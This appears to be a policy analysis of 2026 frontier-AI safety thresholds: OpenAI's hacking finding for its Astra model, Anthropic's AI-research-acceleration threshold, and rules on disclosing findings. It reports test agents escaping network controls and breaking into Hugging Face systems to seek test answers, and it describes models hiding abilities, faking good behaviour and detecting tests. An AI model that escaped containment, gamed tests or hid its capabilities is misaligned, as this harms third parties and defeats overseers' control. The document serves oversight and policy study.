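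Even if the provisional finding should have counted, it is debatable when the halt would have ended. OpenAI could argue that it specified its safeguards at once, because it published a list of controls on 7 August. That argument is a little weak, because the company was still defining and implementing its security requirements in the following weeks. On a strict reading, all work on Astra should have stopped until the company had finished doing so.

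The dispute stopped mattering in practice on 1 September, when OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company never publicly accepted that Astra was Critical and still lacked adequate safeguards.

This is partly how early escalation should work, since its purpose is to have protections ready by the time the finding is confirmed or ruled out. It also lets a company avoid the halt by finishing its safeguards before it confirms the finding. OpenAI gave no sign of delaying its conclusion for that reason, but a rule that takes effect only on formal confirmation gives a company a motive to delay, and outsiders would struggle to notice. The framework could remove the motive by stating what OpenAI must stop, and for how long, when it can't rule out Critical.

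### What the further tests added

Astra's early results included a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. It did so even at the lowest level of reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI listed this among the model's top results in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, but warned in the system card that the score might be too high because Astra may have seen the flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and succeeded with that.

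OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. The table shows the results on this and other tests. The percentages come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an online commentary on the launch, and the counts come from OpenAI's system card.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks based on 20 recently published flaws | 39.0% | 11.5% |
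| Attacks based on 869 known flaws in many kinds of software | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| Working out what a program does without its source code, in one attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Breaking through software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Irregular's tests on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |

The drop from 100% to 39% shows that the first score was a poor guide to how Astra would handle unfamiliar flaws. It doesn't show how much of that score came from memory, because the newer flaws may also have been harder. On the new set, Astra was more than three times as successful as GPT-5.6 Sol. With only 20 flaws, the standard error is at most about 11 percentage points for Astra and 7 for Sol, so the 27.5-point gap is roughly two standard errors or more. That is fairly good evidence of a real improvement, and Astra also found and used two previously unknown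 flaws.

The expert assessments came closer to what the threshold describes. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both with strong protections, and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The specialists supervised for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Human experts usually guide such work, and this rule tested whether Astra could do it without them.

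Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack. It broke into the public release 12 hours later. In the operating system test, Astra started with an ordinary user account and gained full control of the system within 12 hours.

The browser test shows why confirmation is useful. The first success was real, but someone could fairly have objected that the target was too easy, and half a day of further work resolved the objection. The three periods add up to 53 hours, so the model's running time accounts for little of the 25 days. Building a new benchmark, setting up the targets and checking the attacks probably took much longer, though OpenAI hasn't published dates for these steps.

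Irregular's results were less clear. Astra found unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges at the highest level. Seven failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 35%. But OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's own experts reported success against two.

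OpenAI's conclusion therefore depended on how hardened a target has to be and how many count as "many". Its own experts' results are strong evidence that the early concern was justified. But they show less clearly than a preset score would have that Astra crossed the threshold, and another company might have placed the same results at the upper end of High.

### The warning OpenAI let pass

The Hugging Face incident came before the Astra finding and did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing several models with reduced safeguards to measure their full capabilities. On 8 July, agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for answers to the test.

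OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After the agents' activity knocked out a shared service in early July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents found another way out the next day.

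Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI accepted that, with hindsight, some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

Escalation came late in almost every respect. Some staff knew in May that agents were getting around their restrictions, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand how important this was. The warnings concerned the agents' behaviour rather than a test score, so a capability threshold alone would not have caught them. The harm came during testing, before safeguards tied to release would have applied.

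The incident probably also made OpenAI more willing to act on Astra. Constantin counted at least three escapes from the company's test environments in three weeks. After those escapes, executives had little reason to assume that a model better at hacking would stay contained.

### What the response cost

OpenAI delayed Astra's release, but it had never announced a release date, so outsiders can't calculate the delay. The finding can't have added more than 28 days, the time between 6 August and 3 September, because there was no finding before 6 August.

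Monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, though this varied a lot between tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company later added similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost". Monitoring that began during an investigation has continued after it, as Anthropic's biological safeguards did.

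OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users might have to review a flagged action before continuing. In software that uses Astra through the API, the task would end.

Security professionals were most affected. They often write a harmless attack to prove that a flaw is real, which helps them decide which flaws to fix first. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such attacks with the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

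Little of that gap was new, however. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High, completed 5% and 8% of the same requests with its standard safeguards. The restriction specific to Astra was that only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work at launch, while other vetted defenders had to wait. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI was giving vetted defenders an alternative, a more permissive version of Sol, when many of them were complaining of frequent refusals from all the leading models.

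### Which warning caused which cost

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It has given slightly different explanations for the pause, so it is unclear how much of it was a response to the Astra finding. In August it presented the pause as part of its response to both the Astra finding and the Hugging Face incident. It also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September it wrote that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident in order to strengthen its systems, and that this included some training of Astra.

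None of these posts gives the pause's start and end dates, so outsiders can't check whether it started before 6 August. The table shows how far the costs can be separated using OpenAI's statements.

| Cost | Cause |
|---|---|
| Pausing Astra work that didn't meet the August controls | Mainly the Astra finding |
| Monitoring every use of Astra with tools | The Astra finding |
| Stopping research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, straight after the incident | Hugging Face |
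| Pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks | Hugging Face in the September account; both in the August one |
| Holding back the largest reinforcement-learning run until 28 August | Both |
| Rebuilding research systems with stronger isolation | Both |
| Releasing Astra later | Both, in unknown proportions |

Nobody can attribute the largest disruptions to a specific cause. If the training pause was purely a response to Hugging Face, the Astra finding led to some paused workloads, extra monitoring and a delay of up to four weeks. If the finding caused or lengthened the pause, it was considerably more disruptive. OpenAI hasn't put a price on the disruption in either case.

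Most of these costs also don't count as false-alarm costs in the break-even rule, because Astra needed the safeguards. If the later tests had cleared Astra, the delay and the paused work would have counted, but OpenAI would still have needed to fix the weaknesses that the Hugging Face agents found.

### The British results in December

The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its tests almost three months after the release. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, beat a simulated network called Zero Energy, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. AISI built Zero Energy as one of a series of networks, in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's security design had been reviewed.

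The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cybersecurity safeguards, so a member of the public using Astra wouldn't get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power.

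GPT-6 Astra's result matters more than its successor's because Astra is the model OpenAI restricted in August. An outside body found the same large gap between Astra and Sol that OpenAI had reported, which makes it hard to argue that OpenAI exaggerated the improvement or that contaminated benchmarks caused it. The result is weaker evidence that Astra meets the exact definition of Critical, since Zero Energy is a simulation and nobody was defending it.

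The results appeared 116 days after OpenAI announced its doubts. If the company had waited for outside evidence of this quality before restricting Astra, staff would have worked with the model without restrictions for nearly four months.

### What one true alarm can show

OpenAI later concluded that its first judgement was right, and AISI's results broadly support that conclusion. But one correct alarm is very little evidence of how often such alarms are wrong. Even if 19 out of 20 "cannot rule out" findings were false, the first one examined would have a 5% chance of being true. Astra also doesn't help estimate the false-alarm rate used in the earlier calculations, because that rate concerns only harmless models.

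The case may also be unusual because it is public. A company might investigate several worrying results each year, clear the models and never mention the results publicly. To estimate how reliable early findings are, outsiders would need a list of every finding that reached OpenAI's leaders, including those that were never confirmed.

Nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had waited. Astra would have kept working inside the company for another 25 days with weaker controls, although some of the protections added after the Hugging Face incident would still have been in place. Its 10 successes against software like OpenAI's own suggest it could have done damage, but it showed little tendency to do so. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of runs. OpenAI cautions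 that such results don't prove a model is reliable, partly because the model may detect that it is being tested. The company published the results in September, so executives deciding what to do on 6 August may not have had them.

Early escalation may have brought the release forward. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards while it was confirming the finding, so it could release Astra two days after announcing the result. If it had started that work on 1 September and needed the same 28 days, the model would have come out at the end of the month, or earlier with weaker protection. When a model really is dangerous, waiting for confirmation can put a company further behind its competitors than escalating early, although companies worried about competition usually see early escalation as a disadvantage.

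## Anthropic's AI research threshold, where confirmation was slow

OpenAI could test Astra's hacking ability by giving it a browser to break into, but no test of that kind can settle whether a model has reached Anthropic's threshold for AI speeding up AI research. The clearest sign of that speedup is how quickly a company's models improve over many months. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its best model had not reached the threshold then in force. In November, it announced that it had met a later version, because of progress it expected rather than had observed.

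Anthropic warns that faster AI research could make all the other threats in its policy "develop very quickly". Timing matters here because a company would then have less time to test each new model and build safeguards for it.

### Which threshold applied when

Anthropic's policy had four different wordings of this threshold in 2026.

| In force from | Version | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|---|
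| May 2025 | 2.2 | At the lower of two levels, a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research; at the higher, one that could dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 to 3.3 | The same doubling, with a clearer definition: it refers to AI capabilities overall, not to researchers' productivity |
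| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubled rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects and that plausibly comes largely from automation |

The February and November conclusions were therefore about different questions. A model might do a junior researcher's job without doubling the rate of progress, for example if research depends mainly on the computing power available for experiments. The April clarification is based on the same point, since researchers who work twice as fast don't necessarily produce better models twice as fast.

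Doubling the rate of progress is also a higher bar than it may seem. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, as in the policy's example, it would have to grow 81-fold to fit two years of growth into one.

The July version compares progress with both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it had sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as met if progress would have slowed to half its old pace but AI doubled it, keeping it steady. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may well stay steady, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. That is reasonable, though it means a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without ever meeting the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

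### What Anthropic knew in February

Anthropic had already noted, in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the lower level of the old threshold. On 10 February it determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed that level, but acknowledged that the judgement was "more subjective than we would like".

If a model crossed the threshold, the old policy required an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day of the determination. Anthropic had therefore accepted much of the threshold's main requirement without concluding that any model had crossed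 it.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's evidence combined research tasks, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the models. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

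Surveys are a weak guide because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial described by METR (2025), software developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. A survey could therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

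Anthropic's survey about its Mythos model had a similar problem. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what question staff had been given and how long they had spent answering it. It suggested that Anthropic either explain how seriously it took such surveys or stop publishing them.

Counting code avoids relying on opinions, but more code doesn't mean proportionately more research. A discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at METR, gives a simple example in which staff used to spend half their time coding, AI can't speed up the other half, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could at most double their output. If a company's code grows by much more than that, staff may be trying out ideas they would once have dropped, and finding good ones no more often than before.

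Research tasks are useful because someone can check the answers. But the tasks are usually small and well defined, while a researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking. METR found in the same 2025 work that an AI agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review.

METR's later assessment of Mythos 5.1, which it called preliminary, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview (METR, 2026). METR also had ten business days of access to the model and ran a few tests of its own, such as open-ended research and a contest to train a small language model quickly. Tests like these can show how good a model is at research tasks, but not whether the company using it is progressing twice as fast.

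### The August report and the number 1.97

By August, Anthropic was close to the threshold. In its public risk report, it described a substantial speed-up from AI that still fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below a factor of two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

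METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism seems fair. The public wording put Anthropic below its own threshold, but the gap between 1.97 and 2 is only 1.5%, far smaller than the error in any measurement of this kind.

The disagreement about danger was much smaller. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not.

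### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's own assessment, published on 5 November, was a much larger effort. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

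It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, left out that qualification and summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

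The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, most of them internal, into a single scale. To look for acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after, and divide the later slope by the earlier one, as explained in an online summary of the method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A ratio of 2 means models now gain in one year what used to take two.

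METR's ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The result depends on how one does the analysis:

| Choice | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| An earlier estimate, before Anthropic's newest internal models | About 1.7 |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its own index showed, which would make the recent change smaller, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The last row, from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), shows that outsiders tend to notice an acceleration late because the newest models, which raise the estimate, are still inside the company.

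Faster progress meets the threshold only if AI is plausibly a large part of the cause. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

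These two central figures don't clearly meet Anthropic's threshold. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI explains 80% of the increase, the pace would have reached 1.2 without AI. The policy compares progress with the pace the company would expect without much AI help, and 2 divided by 1.2 is only 1.67. On that reading, the pace would have to reach 2.4 to meet the threshold. Someone who uses the old pace as the baseline would conclude that Anthropic had just about met it.

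### What the redactions hid

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. That justification is stronger here than it would be for most safety findings, because describing how AI speeds up research also shows other developers how to do it.

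Still, the index's ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and readers must take METR's word that the redacted evidence supports a figure near 2. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. METR was more guarded, writing that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Its outside review provided an informed opinion but neither confirmed nor cleared the finding.

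### How waiting builds in a delay

The index is a lagging indicator. It changes only after the progress it measures has happened, because a model has to exist before anyone can score it. Leading indicators, such as a model's skill at research tasks or a forecast of the next model's scores, change earlier but are less reliable signs of faster progress.

An invented example shows how long the lag can be. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year on an index, and the pace doubles to 30. New models then rise above the old trend by 1.25 points a month. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, it takes 3.2 months for a new model to score two standard errors above the trend. If turning new research into a finished model takes another three months, the company notices the change more than six months after its research sped up.

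Even then, the developer knows only that progress is faster, not that its pace has doubled. METR had about a year of data after October 2025, and its interval for the speedup still ran from well below 2 to well above 2. A developer that insisted on proof of a doubling could wait for years, or until the acceleration was large enough to be obvious without a statistical test.

OpenAI's 2025 framework builds in a similar delay. A model reaches Critical for AI self-improvement if it meets either a leading or a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is completing a full generation of model improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (OpenAI's example is four weeks), with that pace sustained for several months.

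If a developer waits T months for confirmation while progress runs at s times its old pace, it makes s × T months of progress at the old pace. At OpenAI's fivefold pace, a three-month wait would bring 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, and a six-month wait would bring 30. At Anthropic's twofold pace, a three-month wait would bring only six months of progress. The same wait therefore does more harm when AI is improving faster, which is also when the developer most needs the warning.

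OpenAI's leading indicator is supposed to prevent this, and it would if one agent clearly became better than the best human researchers, but it might not if thousands of merely good agents produced the speed-up together. OpenAI's forecasts can also require extra safeguards before a model reaches Critical, and its High threshold applies much earlier, once a model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. But the instruction to halt development applies at Critical, so under the lagging test it would take effect several months into a fivefold acceleration.

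### Was the November trigger late?

Anthropic made its decision public in documents for its planned share sale, which it revised twice in about two weeks. The wording changed each time, as Zinner traced:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote about the acceleration |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had already failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
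| 9 November | It did not consider its new model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The 9 November entry comes from the model's system card and concerns only that model. It doesn't contradict the next day's filing, which concerns the direction of the whole company. METR's assessment came out on 5 November, but Anthropic had already warned on 2 November that it might be about to meet the threshold, so the publication can't be the whole explanation.

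Anthropic can argue that it was early, because it acted on a forecast while its observed progress, by its own account, still fell short of the threshold. According to the filing, much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", so waiting for observed progress would have meant acting after the research in question was finished.

Critics think the threshold had already been crossed. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded this from METR's report and Anthropic's policy. He was also surprised that the speed-up surprised so many people, including METR's staff. METR's own review was milder, but if the July models had crossed the threshold, the determination came at least 118 days later.

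The policy had included the word "expect" since 8 July. In August Anthropic had an indicator at 1.97, thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2, and knew its models were helping to keep progress fast. It therefore had good reason to expect a doubling soon, even if it hadn't observed one. On the policy's own terms, August looks like the better date and November about three months late. Anthropic's best defence is that it thought its estimate was probably too high and still doubted how much of the 2025 acceleration came from AI.

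Whether those three months mattered depends on how dangerous the models were. If the harm from a false alarm and the weekly harm from waiting are both 1 (invented values), the break-even rule favors acting rather than waiting 13 weeks when the probability that the models had crossed the threshold is above 7%. If the weekly harm is only 0.1, the figure is 43%. METR thought the risk was low, so the second case may be closer. In that case, someone who thought it slightly more likely that the models had not crossed the threshold could reasonably have waited or acted.

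Outsiders can't check a trigger based on a forecast. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, and Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the models, the size of the expected acceleration or its date. The policy also doesn't say how likely or how soon a doubling has to be before it counts as expected. A company that thinks AI will eventually double the pace of research could have declared the threshold met years ago, while one reluctant to declare it could always call its forecast too uncertain. A rule that required, for instance, a 50% chance of doubling within six months would leave less room for either, and people could check later whether the forecast had been right.

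### What meeting the threshold required

Meeting the threshold didn't require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy lists what the company plans to do at this point:

- finish ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models
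- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined
- publish risk reports on this work, with review by at least one outside expert

Some of these precautions began long before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by 2 April, and METR had already reviewed parts of its risk reports. The log searches are probably the most relevant precaution because, according to the filing, parts of AI development may become hard for people to understand and control.

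The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them alone. Under them, a developer would need strong evidence that even a chief executive with full access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead over every competitor. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with similar models can show the risk is contained and that its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met.

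Anthropic must get a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the AI research threshold. The reviewers would see everything except what the law requires Anthropic to withhold, and Anthropic would ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. But when Anthropic announced in November that the threshold had been met, it did not name a model that had crossed it, and it had just written that Mythos 5.2 probably had not. On a literal reading, the review might not be compulsory yet. In the filing, Anthropic promised further reports and said it was still "evaluating the implications". Under its own schedule, the next full risk report is due by February 2027.

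## When outsiders are told of an unconfirmed finding

METR staff began studying the speed-up at Anthropic in August 2026, almost three months before the company announced that it had met its AI research threshold. The public received a redacted account in November. This shows that a developer can share an uncertain finding with one outside body months before telling everyone else.

Telling outsiders is a separate decision from escalating inside the company. The developer's leaders need to know because they can restrict, pause or protect the model. Outsiders usually can't do these things, but they can prepare. A government agency that hears a model may be good at hacking can press power companies to fix known flaws sooner. An outside evaluator can run tests the developer lacks the expertise for. Another developer can check its own models for the same skill.

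Telling outsiders can also do harm. If the finding leaks, thieves learn which model is worth stealing and competitors may speed up. An official may mistake "we cannot rule it out" for a confirmed danger, or a government may press the company to stop work or hand over the model. These risks are much smaller when a test team tells its own chief executive, so a developer can have good reason to escalate a finding internally on the first day but wait before telling anyone outside.

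### Sharing the early signs

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, Apollo Research, 2024) found that outsiders often heard about dangerous capabilities only when a developer released the model, or later. OpenAI made GPT-4o available on 14 May 2024 but didn't publish its system card until 8 August. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, but it was unclear when.

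Pistillo and Stix propose that developers break each dangerous capability down into "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills a model must have first. A burglar, for example, needs good hand-eye coordination to pick a lock, and must be able to pick a lock before emptying a vault. Developers would arrange these skills in zones of increasing concern that lead to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

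Their worked example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers don't share. In the early zones, the model can reason about itself and about people's power over it. Further along, it can work out that it is more likely to succeed if nobody discovers its goals. Later it can hide its abilities and fake good behaviour in tests, first under weak oversight and then under strong.

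Pistillo and Stix propose that a developer report each skill to a government AI safety institute when it first identifies the skill, before releasing the model. They chose these institutes because the institutes have technical staff, don't compete with developers and mostly have no power to punish them. An institute would guard the information more tightly as a model got closer to the red line, and classify it if necessary. It would also warn foreign institutes that could keep the information secure, leaving out technical details where it had to.

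Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes that developers report the intermediate skills that lead to a dangerous capability. This suits unconfirmed findings, because a developer can report, for example, that a model has found flaws in well-protected software but hasn't exploited any, without claiming that the model is dangerous. But every leading model now has most of the earliest skills, so reporting each one would create a lot of paperwork and little warning. The proposal also doesn't specify how reliable a test must be before its result counts as identifying a skill. The paper suggests using the same skills as triggers in companies' own safety policies, where they would work much like alert thresholds.

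### Telling people who can respond

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal based partly on interviews with 66 experts, adapts a practice from computer security. A researcher who finds a software flaw often tells the maker privately, so that it can be fixed before attackers hear of it. The proposal would treat dual-use capabilities, which can be used for both attack and defence, in a similar way. "Finders" would report evidence to a coordinator, who would pass the important reports to "defenders", the organisations able to reduce the harm.

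In its example, a company discovers partway through a training run that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The company tells the coordinator, who informs the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA checks the test and alerts the National Security Council while the company tightens security around the model. Agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws, which infrastructure operators fix. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have very little effect.

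An agency would probably take longer to verify such a result than in the example, and operators would probably take longer to act on it. Still, a false alarm about hacking wouldn't waste all of this work, because fixing real flaws is worthwhile even if the model is less capable than its developer feared.

| | Pistillo and Stix | *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | AI developers | Developers, outside evaluators, independent researchers and government testers |
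| What they report | Skills that a dangerous capability depends on | Evidence of the capability itself |
| When | When the developer first identifies the skill, before release | As early as possible, before the information becomes public |
| First recipient | A government AI safety institute | A coordinator, ideally inside the US government |
| Who hears next | Institutes in other countries | Government agencies, AI companies and others who can respond, such as firms that make DNA to order |

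The second proposal could achieve more, but it requires telling more people, which makes leaks more likely. According to the proposal, vague definitions could also lead companies to report too much, because they fear liability for staying silent, or too little, because they aren't sure the law will protect them.

Too many reports would be a serious problem for a small institute. Suppose eight developers each send two notices a month, and a specialist needs three weeks to check each one. Checking a year's 192 notices would take 576 weeks of work, or about 13 full-time specialists. The institute would have to concentrate on findings near a red line and file most of the others without checking them.

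The coordinated-disclosure proposal was based partly on a 2023 US executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Pistillo and Stix based their proposal on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises by developers. Developers' main reporting duties now come from US state laws and European Union law.

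### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois based their laws on what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the same core template. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and require developers to report a "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law, gives four kinds:

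- someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The fourth kind doesn't require injury but excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. A catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

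California's law is already in force. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That law and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but companies can choose whether to follow its code of practice (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The table separates duties that follow an incident from those that apply without one.

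| Rule | Triggering event | Certainty required | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | A determination, or reasonable belief, that it occurred | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | Reasonable belief that it occurred | 72 hours | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
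| EU code | Serious incident | For disruption of critical infrastructure, reasonable suspicion that the model caused it | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office |
| All three states | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | None specified | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The agency or office that receives incident reports |
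| EU AI Act | A model has "high impact capabilities" | The condition is met, or the developer knows it will be | Without delay, and within two weeks | European Commission |
| EU code | Placing a model on the market | None specified | Before the model goes on the market | AI Office |
| All three states | Release of a new frontier model | None specified | By the release date | The public |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three state laws also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU incident rules in the table come from BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

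New York and Illinois can require a developer to report an incident before it is certain that one occurred. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72-hour reporting period can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and the developer can correct its report later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of SB 315, uses the same standard, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law kept it. A similar standard would work well for capability findings, but the existing one applies only when the developer believes that an incident has already occurred, not when it believes that its model could cause one.

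That is a little odd given the laws' stated purpose, because someone may already be dead by the time a capability produces a reportable incident. Legislators in California and New York wrote that incident reports would help the government monitor the situation if dangerous capabilities emerged, and those in California added that the reports would help it respond.

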